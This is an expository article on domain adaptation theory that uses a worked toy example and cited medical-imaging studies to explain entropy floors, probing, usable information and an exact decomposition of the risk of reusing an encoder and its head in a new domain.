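# Domain adaptation theory: how the label information in a representation limits its reuse in a new domain

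## What it means to reuse a representation in a new domain

Domain adaptation is the area of machine learning concerned with predictors trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a hospital might train a program to find signs of disease in its own X-rays, and a second hospital with different scanners and patients might want to use it. A *domain* is a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, which specifies how often each input occurs and how often each label occurs with it. The predictor is trained on the *source domain*, normally with plenty of labelled examples, and used on the *target domain*, which often has few labels or none. The theory is about how much accuracy the predictor keeps in the target domain and how much of the loss could be predicted in advance.

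Most predictors now have two parts. An *encoder* φ turns an input X into a *representation* Z = φ(X), typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. A *head* f takes Z and outputs a label or a probability for each label. In an image classifier, the head may be just the last layer and the encoder the rest of the network. Training an encoder takes far more computation than training a head, so people want to reuse encoders.

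The *risk* of a predictor in a domain is its expected loss there, R(f∘φ) = E[ℓ(f(φ(X)), Y)], where ℓ is the loss on one example and E averages over the domain. For the *error rate*, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the share of mistakes. For the *log loss*, ℓ is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the head gave to the true label. The loss is 0 if q is 1, 1 bit if q is one half, and infinite if q is 0. Users mostly care about the error rate, but theorists like log loss because it makes the algebra exact and reflects changes in the predicted probabilities even when the predicted labels stay the same.

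### A classifier that changes hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran them unchanged on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network gives every possible finding a score, and a threshold tuned on NIH data turns the score into a yes or a no.

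The scores still ranked X-rays well in the new domains. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. For one of the networks, DenseNet-121, the average AUROC over eight findings fell only slightly, from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. The ranking improved in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner.

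The thresholds did not transfer well. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it flagged only one of 121 X-rays with edema. It still ranked X-rays for edema with an AUROC above 0.82. The other network's sensitivity for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) instead rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

Transfer between two collections of eye images went worse. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a network to grade retinal damage from diabetes on one collection, APTOS 2019, and tested it on another, Messidor-2. Sensitivity for cases serious enough to refer fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. The ranking of cases also got worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.984 to 0.795. Using labels from Messidor-2 to choose a new threshold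 raised sensitivity to 67.6%, but specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, dropped from 96.6% to 77.7%. The two collections follow different grading protocols, so part of the disagreement may come from the labels. Sensitivity on Messidor-2 also ranged from 16.0% to 35.0% across four training runs, so the 35.0% figure comes from the run with the highest sensitivity.

Camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the woods, cause the same problem as hospitals because each one photographs the same background over and over. Beery, Van Horn and Perona, cited in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), showed that species classifiers learn to rely on that background, so a test on held-out pictures from the same cameras badly overstates accuracy at a new site.

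A change of domain can be visible in the representation itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) passed lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres through the encoder Phikon-v2 and clustered the resulting representations. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match, the clusters' agreement was 0.46 with the medical centre and 0.00 with the presence of tumour. Images from three centres that shared a scanner model formed a single cloud of points. After the team fine-tuned the encoder, agreement was 0.01 with the centre and 0.67 with tumour.

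The original encoder could have held information about tumours that the clustering missed, because clustering picks up the largest differences in a representation, while a head can also use small ones. On a separate suite of 16 tissue datasets, a simple linear head scored 79.3 on the original encoder and 80.7 on the fine-tuned one, a far smaller change than one would expect from the clusters.

### Keeping the head or refitting it

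"Reusing a representation" can mean two things, and the hospital cases are confusing until one separates them.

One way to reuse a representation is to keep the encoder φ and the source head together and run both in the target domain. If f_S is the head fitted in the source domain and R_T is risk in the target domain, the quantity of interest is R_T(f_S∘φ). This approach is attractive because it needs no target labels. The second hospital takes it when it installs the program as delivered.

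Alternatively, one can keep only the encoder and fit a new head on labelled target examples. The relevant risk is then the smallest R_T(f∘φ) that any allowed head f can reach. With unlimited target labels, the new head can reach this minimum, which is no higher than R_T(f_S∘φ) if the source head is among the allowed heads. With only a few labels, the new head may fit the noise in them and have a higher target risk than the source head.

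Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, formally define the risk of an encoder with its original head and its risk after refitting the head, and show that the first predicts the second poorly. In nine matched pairs of encoders trained on CIFAR-100 images, performance on the source task differed by 0.0036 on average. After refitting on a few labelled examples, the gap was 0.1718. Their experiments change the task rather than the domain, but one of their results also applies to a new domain. If an encoder gives two inputs the same representation but they need different labels, no head can label both correctly, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

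*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) suggests that a network's head, its last linear layer, is to blame for poor accuracy in a new domain more often than one might guess. The paper trained networks on several domains, froze the encoders, and refitted only the head with labelled data from the test domain added, which the benchmark's usual rules forbid. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent over the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy from retraining the whole network with the same added data, though a few domains kept a gap of about 5 percent. Encoders with only general pretraining did much worse, so the result depends on the encoder having already trained on the task.

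In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. It did poorly on birds in the wrong surroundings, with 38.4% accuracy on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. The representation already contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but the head gave too much weight to the background. They also found that, in composite images where an easy digit always matched the label, a refitted head could still recover the information in the harder half of the picture when it showed digits or clothing, but not reliably when it showed cars and trucks.

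In *linear probing*, the linear version of refitting, practitioners freeze the encoder and train one new layer. This takes little compute and is popular in medical imaging, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that a new layer can't repair the underlying representation when the new domain is very different from the original one.

Boumeshed and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance with a minimal refit, changing only the threshold, which is one number in the head. They did not fit a whole new head, so their figures don't show whether the encoder had dropped the missing information or the old head was weighting it badly.

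### Three inputs and two encoders

Suppose only three inputs exist, a, b1 and b2, and the label is 0 or 1. For example, a could be a common and fairly clear sign of disease, b1 an X-ray shadow that always means disease, and b2 a similar-looking shadow from a harmless implant.

| Input | Chance that Y = 1 (both domains) | Source probability | Target probability | Coarse encoder | Fine encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
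| a | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | A | a |
| b1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | B | b1 |
| b2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | B | b2 |

The rule that links inputs to labels is the same in both domains, and only the frequencies of the inputs change. In the target hospital, a is half as common as in the source and b2 is about five times as common. The fine encoder maps the three inputs to different values. The coarse encoder maps both shadows to the single value B.

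For a head that receives only the value B, the probability that Y = 1 is the share of b1 among the inputs that the coarse encoder maps to B. This share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6 in the source domain and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 0.3 in the target domain. The probability halves even though b1 still always means disease and b2 never does, because it is an average over the two inputs and their weights change in the new domain.

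### Measuring uncertainty and change

Subscripts S and T mark the source and target domains. All logarithms are base 2, so information is measured in bits.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a label is: H(Y) = Σ P(y) log₂(1/P(y)), summed over the possible labels. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Given input a, Y has a 95% chance of being 1, so its entropy is 0.286 bits, compared with 0 bits given b1 or b2.

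*KL divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)), is the average extra log loss a head incurs by predicting q when the true distribution is p. For example, if a head gives B a probability of 0.6 in the target domain, where the true probability is 0.3, its average log loss is 0.265 bits higher than necessary. The extra loss is zero only when the prediction matches the true distribution, so the *best head* in a domain, as measured by log loss, outputs the true label distribution given the representation, P(Y|Z).

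*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, d(P_S, P_T) = max |P_S(E) − P_T(E)| over all events E. For the three inputs, the event "X = a" gives the largest difference. Its probabilities are 0.80 and 0.40, so the distance is 0.40.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of values with nonzero probability, supp(P) = {x : P(x) > 0}. In the toy case, the source and target have the same support. Real hospitals may well have different supports, and the source data provide no evidence about values outside the source support.

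Three kinds of change between domains need names.

- *Input shift* is a change in how often inputs occur, P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X). The same term serves for representations, with Z in place of X, where the context makes that clear.
- *Label shift* is a change in the overall proportions of the labels, P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y). In the toy case the share of Y = 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.56.
- *Conditional label shift* is a change in the label distribution given the same representation value, P_S(Y|Z=z) ≠ P_T(Y|Z=z) for some z that occurs in both domains. The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 at B is a case of it.

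Usage varies, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, follows the common convention that the name of a shift also specifies what stays fixed. "Covariate shift" is an input shift with P(Y|X) unchanged, and "label shift" is a change in label proportions with P(X|Y) unchanged. The toy case keeps P(Y|X) fixed but changes P(X|Y), because the input a makes up 86% of the positive cases in the source domain and 68% in the target. Zhao considers it the most common mistake in the field to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is believable. In the toy case, someone could check the inputs, find P(Y|X) stable, and still have a conditional label shift in the representation, because the coarse encoder produces one from a pure input shift.

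### The question about encoders

If we fit the head with the lowest error in the source domain and use it unchanged in the target domain, the error rate rises from 0.12 to 0.44 with the coarse encoder and falls from 0.04 to 0.02 with the fine encoder. The inputs, the labelling rule and the change in frequencies are the same in both cases, so the encoder accounts for the whole difference.

In *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) ask what information a representation elicits for domain adaptation. The classic bounds on target risk include a term that depends on the entire class of available predictors, so it is the same for every encoder in the class. Wu and colleagues instead pair each encoder with its own best head and decompose the target risk exactly.

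Anyone who wants to reuse an encoder then has several judgements to make, roughly in this order:

- how much the representation says about the labels, and how much label information the encoder discarded;
- how far the inputs, and the representations, have moved;
- whether a given representation value still goes with the same label probabilities, or has changed its meaning as B did;
- whether the new domain depends on a distinction that hardly mattered in the old one;
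- whether unlabelled target data can settle these points or somebody has to pay for labels;
- whether a different way of training the encoder, for instance on several labelled domains, would have avoided the problem;
- how far to trust any of these numbers when they come from a finite sample.

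## Measuring what a representation says about the labels

Log loss is the natural way to measure the label information in a representation, because the lowest log loss any head can reach has an exact formula.

### The floor under every head

Take a domain D, an encoder, and a head that gives label y the probability q(y|z) when the representation is z. Multiplying and dividing by the true label probability inside the logarithm splits the head's expected log loss in two:

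E_D[log₂ 1/q(Y|Z)] = E_D[log₂ 1/P_D(Y|Z)] + E_D[log₂ P_D(Y|Z)/q(Y|Z)]

The first term on the right is the *label entropy given the representation*, H_D(Y|Z). It is the entropy of the label at each value z, averaged over how often z occurs in D. The remaining term, for a fixed z, is the KL divergence from the true label distribution to the head's output. So, with no approximation,

log loss of the head in D = H_D(Y|Z) + E_D[D(P_D(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))]

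KL divergence is never negative, so no head's loss can be below H_D(Y|Z), and only the best head for that domain reaches it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) used this identity to measure what language models encode about grammar. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) extended it to systems that compress the representation before it reaches the head, which adds a non-negative term for the label information lost in compression.

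A head that always outputs one half gives an easy check that log loss equals the floor plus the expected KL divergence. With two labels, its log loss is exactly 1 bit in any domain. For the coarse encoder in the target domain, the floor is 0.643 bits and this head's expected KL divergence is 0.357 bits, which add up to 1 bit.

The floor depends on both the encoder and the domain. In the source domain, the coarse encoder sends 80% of inputs to A, where the label entropy is 0.286 bits, and 20% to B, where it is 0.971 bits, so its floor is 0.80 × 0.286 + 0.20 × 0.971 = 0.423 bits. In the target domain, it sends 40% of inputs to A, where the label entropy is still 0.286 bits, and 60% to B, where it is 0.881 bits, so its floor rises to 0.40 × 0.286 + 0.60 × 0.881 = 0.643 bits. The fine encoder's floor falls from 0.229 bits in the source domain to 0.115 bits in the target domain. Refitting the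 head in the target domain can remove the KL term, but it can't change either encoder's floor.

### Noisy labels and discarded information

A high floor can mean that the labels are hard to predict from anything, or that the encoder threw something away. Because Z is a function of X, knowing Z adds nothing once X is known, so H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X). The definition of conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), then rearranges to

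H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|Z)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the whole input, and no encoder can lower it. I(X;Y|Z) is the *information deficit*, the label information in the input that the encoder discards. This identity and the floor identity both hold separately in each domain.

In the toy case only the input a has an uncertain label, so H(Y|X) is 0.229 bits in the source and 0.115 in the target. The fine encoder has no deficit. The coarse encoder's deficit is 0.194 bits in the source and 0.529 in the target, all of it from merging b1 and b2. (When only the input frequencies change, Tavakoli and Bose prove, a deficit can grow by at most the largest factor by which any input became more common.)

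Mutual information, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), can be misleading when comparing domains because it also depends on the label entropy H(Y). For the coarse encoder, it rises from 0.106 bits in the source to 0.346 in the target, but the remaining uncertainty about the labels, H(Y|Z), also rises from 0.423 to 0.644 bits. Both can rise because the target labels are nearly balanced, so H(Y) is 0.990 bits in the target compared with 0.529 in the source.

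A positive deficit means that a predictor with access to the input as well as the representation could do better, though a particular trained predictor may not. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify each node of a graph by mixing its attributes with those of its neighbours. They added a separate predictor that sees only the node's own attributes, and averaged the two predictions. They measured quality by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. They proved that when the added predictor is the weaker of the two, some weighted average beats the graph network alone exactly when the expected squared disagreement between the predictors exceeds the gap between their Brier scores, so a weaker predictor can help if its errors differ enough from the network's.

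### From bits to error rates

Entropy gives only upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible error rate. Suppose there are two labels, and let e be the probability of the less likely label when the representation has the value z. The lowest possible error rate at z is then e, and the entropy of the label at z is h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1−e) log₂(1/(1−e)).

For e up to one half, h(e) is at least 2e. Averaging over z shows that the best error is at most half the entropy in bits. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit this bound to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. It holds for any finite number of labels.

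The curve is also concave, so the average of h(e) over z is at most h of the average error. This gives H(Y|Z) ≤ h(best error), which is *Fano's inequality* for two labels. With K labels the bound gains a term and becomes H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K−1), where e is now the overall best error. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains the two terms intuitively. Learning whether the guess is right resolves h(e) bits, and in the fraction e of cases where it is wrong, at most log₂(K−1) bits remain.

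| Encoder and domain | H(Y\|X) | Deficit | Floor H(Y\|Z) | Error at least | Error at most | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, source | 0.229 | 0.194 | 0.423 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Coarse, target | 0.115 | 0.529 | 0.643 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Fine, source | 0.229 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fine, target | 0.115 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The coarse encoder's target floor of 0.643 bits is enough on its own to show that no head using this encoder will get below 16% error in the new hospital.

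However, the bracket is too wide to rank encoders with similar floors. For example, an encoder whose output determines the label for 40% of inputs and leaves two equally likely labels for the rest has a floor of 0.60 bits, lower than the coarse encoder's 0.643. But its best error is 0.30, higher than the coarse encoder's 0.20. The bracket also widens with more labels. With 100 labels, a floor of 1 bit puts the best error anywhere between about 0.09 and 0.50. If the error rate matters, it is better to measure it directly as well.

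### Estimating the floor with probes

Nobody knows P(Y|Z) for a real encoder, so the floor has to come from data. The usual tool is a *probe*, a head that someone trains on a frozen representation in order to measure it. The floor identity dictates most of the procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and run it on labelled examples from the domain in question. Source examples measure only the source floor.
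2. Split the examples into training, validation and test parts, keeping each patient's X-rays together.
3. Fit probes of increasing capacity, from a constant that ignores Z, through a linear layer, to larger and larger neural networks.
4. Pick the probe with the lowest validation log loss and report its log loss on the test part.
5. Repeat with smaller training sets to see whether the loss has stopped falling.

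The result is an upper estimate of H(Y|Z), because the probe's expected loss is the floor plus its own KL divergence from the truth. Pimentel and colleagues drew the conclusion that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate. That went against common advice to keep probes simple so that they don't "learn the task" themselves. (The test loss can still dip below the true floor by luck if the test set is small.)

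The loss must be measured on held-out data because a large probe can memorise its training labels. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how far a probe's training accuracy can exceed chance when the labels are random. For a probe with P bits of capacity trained on N examples, the bound scales as √(P/N). A probe with far more capacity than examples can therefore reach high training accuracy even when the representation contains no information about the labels.

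Log loss is also better to record than accuracy. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) argues that accuracy only loosely approximates the information a probe extracts.

Estimating the deficit is harder. The difference between the losses of a probe on Z and a probe on the raw input can be too large, too small or even negative, because each loss exceeds its lowest possible value by an unknown amount. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar estimate of theirs. *InfoTaxa* (2026), on grouping images of species, uses a small neural network as the main probe on held-out folds, with linear, wider and non-parametric probes as checks. It then fits a probe on the image representation together with an extra signal, and appropriately presents the gain as evidence that the signal adds something, without calling it an estimate of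 conditional information.

Weak probes can produce patterns that have nothing to do with the encoder. In the speech models in *Understanding Probe Behaviors*, the label information a linear probe finds often peaks in a middle layer. The true amount can't rise from one layer to the next, because each layer is computed from the one before, so the rise towards the peak reflects how easily a linear probe can read each layer.

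Using a larger probe sometimes changes the results little. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared how well linear probes and small neural networks could predict, from the representations of six frozen language models, which misconception a student's question would trigger. On one dataset, the linear probe did at least as well in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another, the neural network scored higher in all 12, but by an average of only 0.022 in macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. This is decent evidence that a linear probe finds most of the easily available information in these representations, though a much larger probe or many more examples might reveal more.

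Small training samples distort the measurement at least as much. In *Before the Choice* (2026), also on language models, one control probe scored 0.394 with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421, 0.752 with 852, and 0.886 with still more data. Anyone who stopped at 218 examples would have concluded that most of the information was missing from the representation.

### Information that a limited head can use

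For modern encoders, the information deficit can be zero even when the labels are hard to predict from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that if a network gives every input its own distinct vector, which they consider a mild assumption, then one can in principle recover the input from the vector, so the deficit is exactly zero. The same is true of an encoder that scrambles its inputs beyond recognition, as long as the scrambling is reversible. The coarse encoder merges b1 and b2, but a real network is more likely to place them very close together, where a head trained on a few hundred labels is unlikely to separate them.

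Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed to count only the information that a restricted class of heads can extract. Call the class V. It might contain all linear heads, or all networks of a certain size. Their definitions replace the best head overall with the best head in V:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[log₂ 1/f(Y|Z)]

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

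H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for heads in V that ignore Z, and V must include such heads. I_V(Z→Y) is the *usable information*. It is never negative, and it equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible head. Enlarging V cannot raise H_V(Y|Z), so each probe class in the procedure above gives its own lower bound on the loss, and these bounds fall towards H(Y|Z) as the classes grow.

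Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an encrypted message. The encrypted text contains all the Shannon information about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could break the code. A reader who can't break it gets almost no usable information. Decrypting the text increases the usable information but not the Shannon information. Similarly, a good encoder's output never has more Shannon information about the labels than the raw pixels, but a linear head can use far more of that information from the output than from the pixels.

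Meng and colleagues make a related point with a smaller example, which has two random bits S₁ and S₂ and a label that is 1 when the bits differ. One representation keeps both bits, and another keeps only a single number indicating whether they differ. Both have a deficit of zero. A linear threshold on the single number makes no errors, but the best linear threshold on the two separate bits gets a quarter of cases wrong. The best linear head for log loss on the two bits always outputs one half and has a log loss of one bit, so the usable information for linear heads is zero.

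Researchers disagree about what probing is for. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues are right that simple probes just give worse estimates. But they also noticed that estimating it is then nearly pointless, because a reversible encoder loses no information. For this reason, *Conditional probing* (2021) measures usable information instead of mutual information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also limits the amount of data, so that the measure reflects what a learner can get out of the representation with a given number of examples.

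The right probe for someone reusing an encoder depends on the decision. Ruling an encoder out requires the strongest probe available and plenty of labels, because a weak probe's failure is little evidence against the encoder. To predict how the reused system will perform, one should use the kind of head and the number of labels that the new hospital will have.

The ranking of encoders can reverse as the number of labels changes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: raw pixels, the output of a network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input). The table gives the held-out log loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

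| Labelled examples | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Of the three representations, the autoencoder's code is the best with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936. Whitney and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of loss against labels, setting a target loss in advance, and finding how many labels each representation needs to reach it. For a target of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels and the pixels 31,936, while the autoencoder's code did not reach it even with all the data. With 60 labels, no representation came near 0.1, so under this method it would have been too early to choose one.

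### Equal source accuracy, unequal reuse

Source accuracy is easy to compute, and people often use it to choose encoders. But it depends on both the encoder and its source head, so it doesn't measure how well another head could perform using the encoder's output.

Meng and colleagues produced their CIFAR-100 pairs, which had a mean source gap of 0.0036 and a reuse gap of 0.1718, by training the two encoders in each pair differently. One encoder learned only the source task, judging how two images relate. The other also had to make a *candidate state* recoverable from its output, meaning a label for the distinctions that later tasks would need. Meng and colleagues then discarded every head, froze the encoders and fitted a new rule for each new task. Their measure, low-shot reuse, is the new rule's accuracy averaged over training sets with K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples (per state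 in the main tests).

The extra training did not always help. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, 15 networks trained under three regimes all reached a source validation accuracy of exactly 1.0000, so source accuracy could not have predicted which would be easier to reuse. Low-shot reuse was 0.6410 for the networks trained only on the source task and 0.6040 for those with the extra objective, and the source-only networks scored higher in all five random seeds. With full target labels the gap shrank to 0.0028, so on Shapes3D the encoders differed mainly in how many labels a new head needed.

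In a further experiment, they kept the encoder fixed and changed the coordinates of its output. Each change was reversible, just as shuffling the numbers in a vector is.

| Coordinate convention | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.4096 |
| One change shared by all samples | 0.4099 |
| Two conventions mixed | 0.3449 |
| Four mixed | 0.2679 |
| Eight mixed | 0.1836 |
| Varying from sample to sample | 0.0154 |

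When they told the system which convention applied to each sample and inverted it, reuse returned to 0.4096 in every condition.

The floor, meaning the label entropy given both the altered vector and its convention, never changed. For a head that receives the vector without the convention, the floor can be higher. The shared change did no harm because Meng and colleagues fitted the new rule afterwards, so the rule could adapt to it. A source head that is kept unchanged cannot adapt, so even a shared change of coordinates between two hospitals could ruin its predictions.

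### The distinctions a family of tasks needs

Shapes3D and CIFAR-100 gave opposite results for the same extra training, so calling an encoder reusable is incomplete without naming the tasks. Meng and colleagues make this precise for tasks where the input fully determines the answer. They treat two inputs as equivalent if both have the same answer on every task in a given family of future tasks. The resulting groups are the coarsest description of the input that is enough for the whole family. Adding a task to the family can split groups but never merge them.

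In the toy case, suppose the second hospital only needs to detect whether an X-ray contains a shadow. Then b1 and b2 are equivalent, and the coarse encoder keeps all the information the task requires. If the hospital also wants to flag implants, b1 and b2 need different answers, so an encoder that serves the whole family of tasks must keep all three inputs distinct. A head on the coarse encoder must give the same answer for both shadows, so its lowest possible error on the implant task is 0.08 in the source domain and 0.18 in the target.

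Meng and colleagues tested this idea on new tasks that depended only on the candidate state their extra training had preserved. Low-shot reuse rose by 0.1715, with a 95% interval from 0.0986 to 0.2591. With full labels, the gain was 0.0241 and the interval included zero. They also trained networks on CIFAR-100, where each broad class contains five narrower ones, and added training targets that separated progressively more of the five. Average reuse on held-out tasks rose from 0.2670 to 0.3213 in one network design and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 in another, while source accuracy stayed matched. These gains are modest and apply to tasks chosen because they depend on the distinctions that the extra training targeted.

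An encoder that kept every distinction between inputs would satisfy any family of tasks in this sense, but the labels could be harder to predict from its representation. In the two-bit example, a linear head can fail on the representation that keeps both bits and succeed on the one that keeps only their difference.

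## Splitting the risk in the new domain into exact parts

With the coarse encoder, the best source head has a log loss of 0.423 bits in the source hospital. The same head, unchanged, has a log loss of 0.802 bits in the second hospital. Wu and colleagues proved an equality that accounts for the whole increase of 0.379 bits.

Let f_S be the head that outputs the source label distribution P_S(Y|z) at each representation value z, and let H_S(Y|z) be the entropy of that distribution. Define f_T and H_T(Y|z) in the same way for the target. Then, in log loss,

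R_T(f_S∘φ) = R_S(f_S∘φ) + KL term + entropy-change term + input-shift term

The last three terms are sums over the representation values (integrals if Z is continuous):

- KL term = Σ P_T(z) · D(P_T(Y|z) ‖ P_S(Y|z))
- entropy-change term = Σ P_T(z) · [H_T(Y|z) − H_S(Y|z)]
- input-shift term = Σ [P_T(z) − P_S(z)] · H_S(Y|z)

For the coarse encoder, the equality reads 0.423 + 0.159 − 0.054 + 0.274 = 0.802.

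### The proof

The proof uses a hypothetical distribution M, in which representation values occur as often as in the target but each value has the label probabilities of the source: P_M(z, y) = P_T(z) P_S(y|z). In the toy case, M is a hospital where 60% of X-rays map to B, as in the target, and 60% of those show disease, as in the source. No such hospital needs to exist, because the losses under M can be derived from the source and target.

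One can then get from the source to the target in three steps.

1. Change only the frequencies of the representation values, which leads from the source to M. Both have the same label probabilities at each value, so f_S is the best head in both, and its loss in each is the average of H_S(Y|z). Only the weights in the average differ, so the loss changes by Σ [P_T(z) − P_S(z)] H_S(Y|z), the input-shift term.
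2. Change the label probabilities and refit the head to match, which leads from M to the target with head f_T. The frequencies stay put. The loss was the target-weighted average of H_S(Y|z) and is now that of H_T(Y|z), so it changes by the entropy-change term.
3. Put the old head back. It outputs P_S(Y|z), so by the floor identity its loss exceeds that of f_T by the KL term.

Adding the three changes to the source loss gives the target loss of the old head. No step uses an inequality, so the result is exact.

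| Situation | Frequencies of A and B | Labels | Head | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | source | source | source | 0.423 | 0.12 |
| Hybrid M | target | source | source | 0.697 | 0.26 |
| Target, head refitted | target | target | target | 0.643 | 0.20 |
| Target, head kept | target | target | source | 0.802 | 0.44 |

Each term is the difference between one row's log loss and that of the row above. The label probabilities at A are the same in both hospitals, so the KL and entropy-change terms come entirely from B, which makes up 60% of the target. The KL term is 0.6 × 0.265 = 0.159, and the entropy-change term is 0.6 × (0.881 − 0.971) = −0.054. The input-shift term comes from moving 40% of the X-rays from A, where the source label entropy is 0.286 bits, to B, where it is 0.971 bits.

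With the fine encoder, the KL and entropy-change terms are zero. The input-shift term is −0.115 bits because a, the only input with an uncertain label, is less common in the target. The loss therefore falls from 0.229 to 0.115 bits.

### What each term takes to measure

The KL term is the added risk from keeping the old head when the best head has changed. The entropy-change term compares how predictable the labels are in the two domains at each value of the representation. The input-shift term is the added risk from seeing more of the values that were already hard to label in the source.

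Someone with data from both hospitals can estimate all three from four numbers:

1. the log loss of the source head on held-out labelled source examples;
2. the average entropy of that head's own predictions on target examples, which estimates the loss in M;
3. the log loss of a head refitted in the target, on held-out labelled target examples;
4. the log loss of the source head on labelled target examples.

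The second number needs no target labels, so a hospital with only unlabelled X-rays can estimate the input-shift term. It would predict a loss of 0.697 bits, which would be right if each representation value still implied the same label probabilities. In the toy case, the prediction misses 0.105 bits, the sum of the KL and entropy-change terms, and more unlabelled X-rays would not correct this error. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) excludes this kind of change because studying it requires labelled data from both domains.

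The second number is only as accurate as the head's probabilities. An overconfident head's predictions have too little entropy, which makes the loss in M look smaller than it is. A quick check is to compare the average entropy of the head's predictions with its log loss on held-out source data, since the two should match.

### What refitting the head can fix

Refitting the head removes only the KL term. For the coarse encoder, this removes 0.159 of the extra 0.379 bits and leaves a loss of 0.643 bits, the encoder's floor in the target. The other two terms add up to the rise in the floor from 0.423 to 0.643, which only a different encoder could avoid.

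The entropy-change term can be positive or negative. It is negative in the toy case because 30% of the B cases in the target have disease, and a 30/70 split is more predictable than the source's 60/40. A negative entropy change can also outweigh the KL term. If the share of disease at B had risen from 0.6 to 0.9, the KL divergence at B would be 0.326 bits and the entropy change −0.502, so the old head's loss per B case would be 0.175 bits lower than in the source. Refitting would still help, since the old head gives disease a probability of 0.6 when it should give 0.9. A large KL term therefore means that refitting would help, but it doesn't mean that the old head's loss has risen.

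The size of the entropy change depends only loosely on how far the label probabilities have moved. Tavakoli and Bose use a known result that, with two labels, the entropies of two label distributions at total variation distance t ≤ ½ differ by at most h(t). At B the distance is 0.3, so the limit is 0.881 bits, while the actual difference is 0.090 bits.

### How much harm a shift in the representations can do

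The input-shift term has a simple upper bound. Drop the values that became rarer in the target, whose contributions are negative or zero. Then replace the source entropy at every remaining value with the largest source entropy anywhere. Neither change can lower the sum. What remains is the largest entropy times the total increase in probability, and that total is the total variation distance, so

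input-shift term ≤ max H_S(Y|z) × d(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))

For the coarse encoder the bound is 0.971 × 0.40 = 0.388 bits, compared with a true value of 0.274.

The differences P_T(z) − P_S(z) add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every entropy leaves the input-shift term unchanged. Subtracting the smallest source entropy tightens the bound by replacing the largest entropy with the range of entropies. The bound becomes (0.971 − 0.286) × 0.40 = 0.274, which is exact here because z takes only two values.

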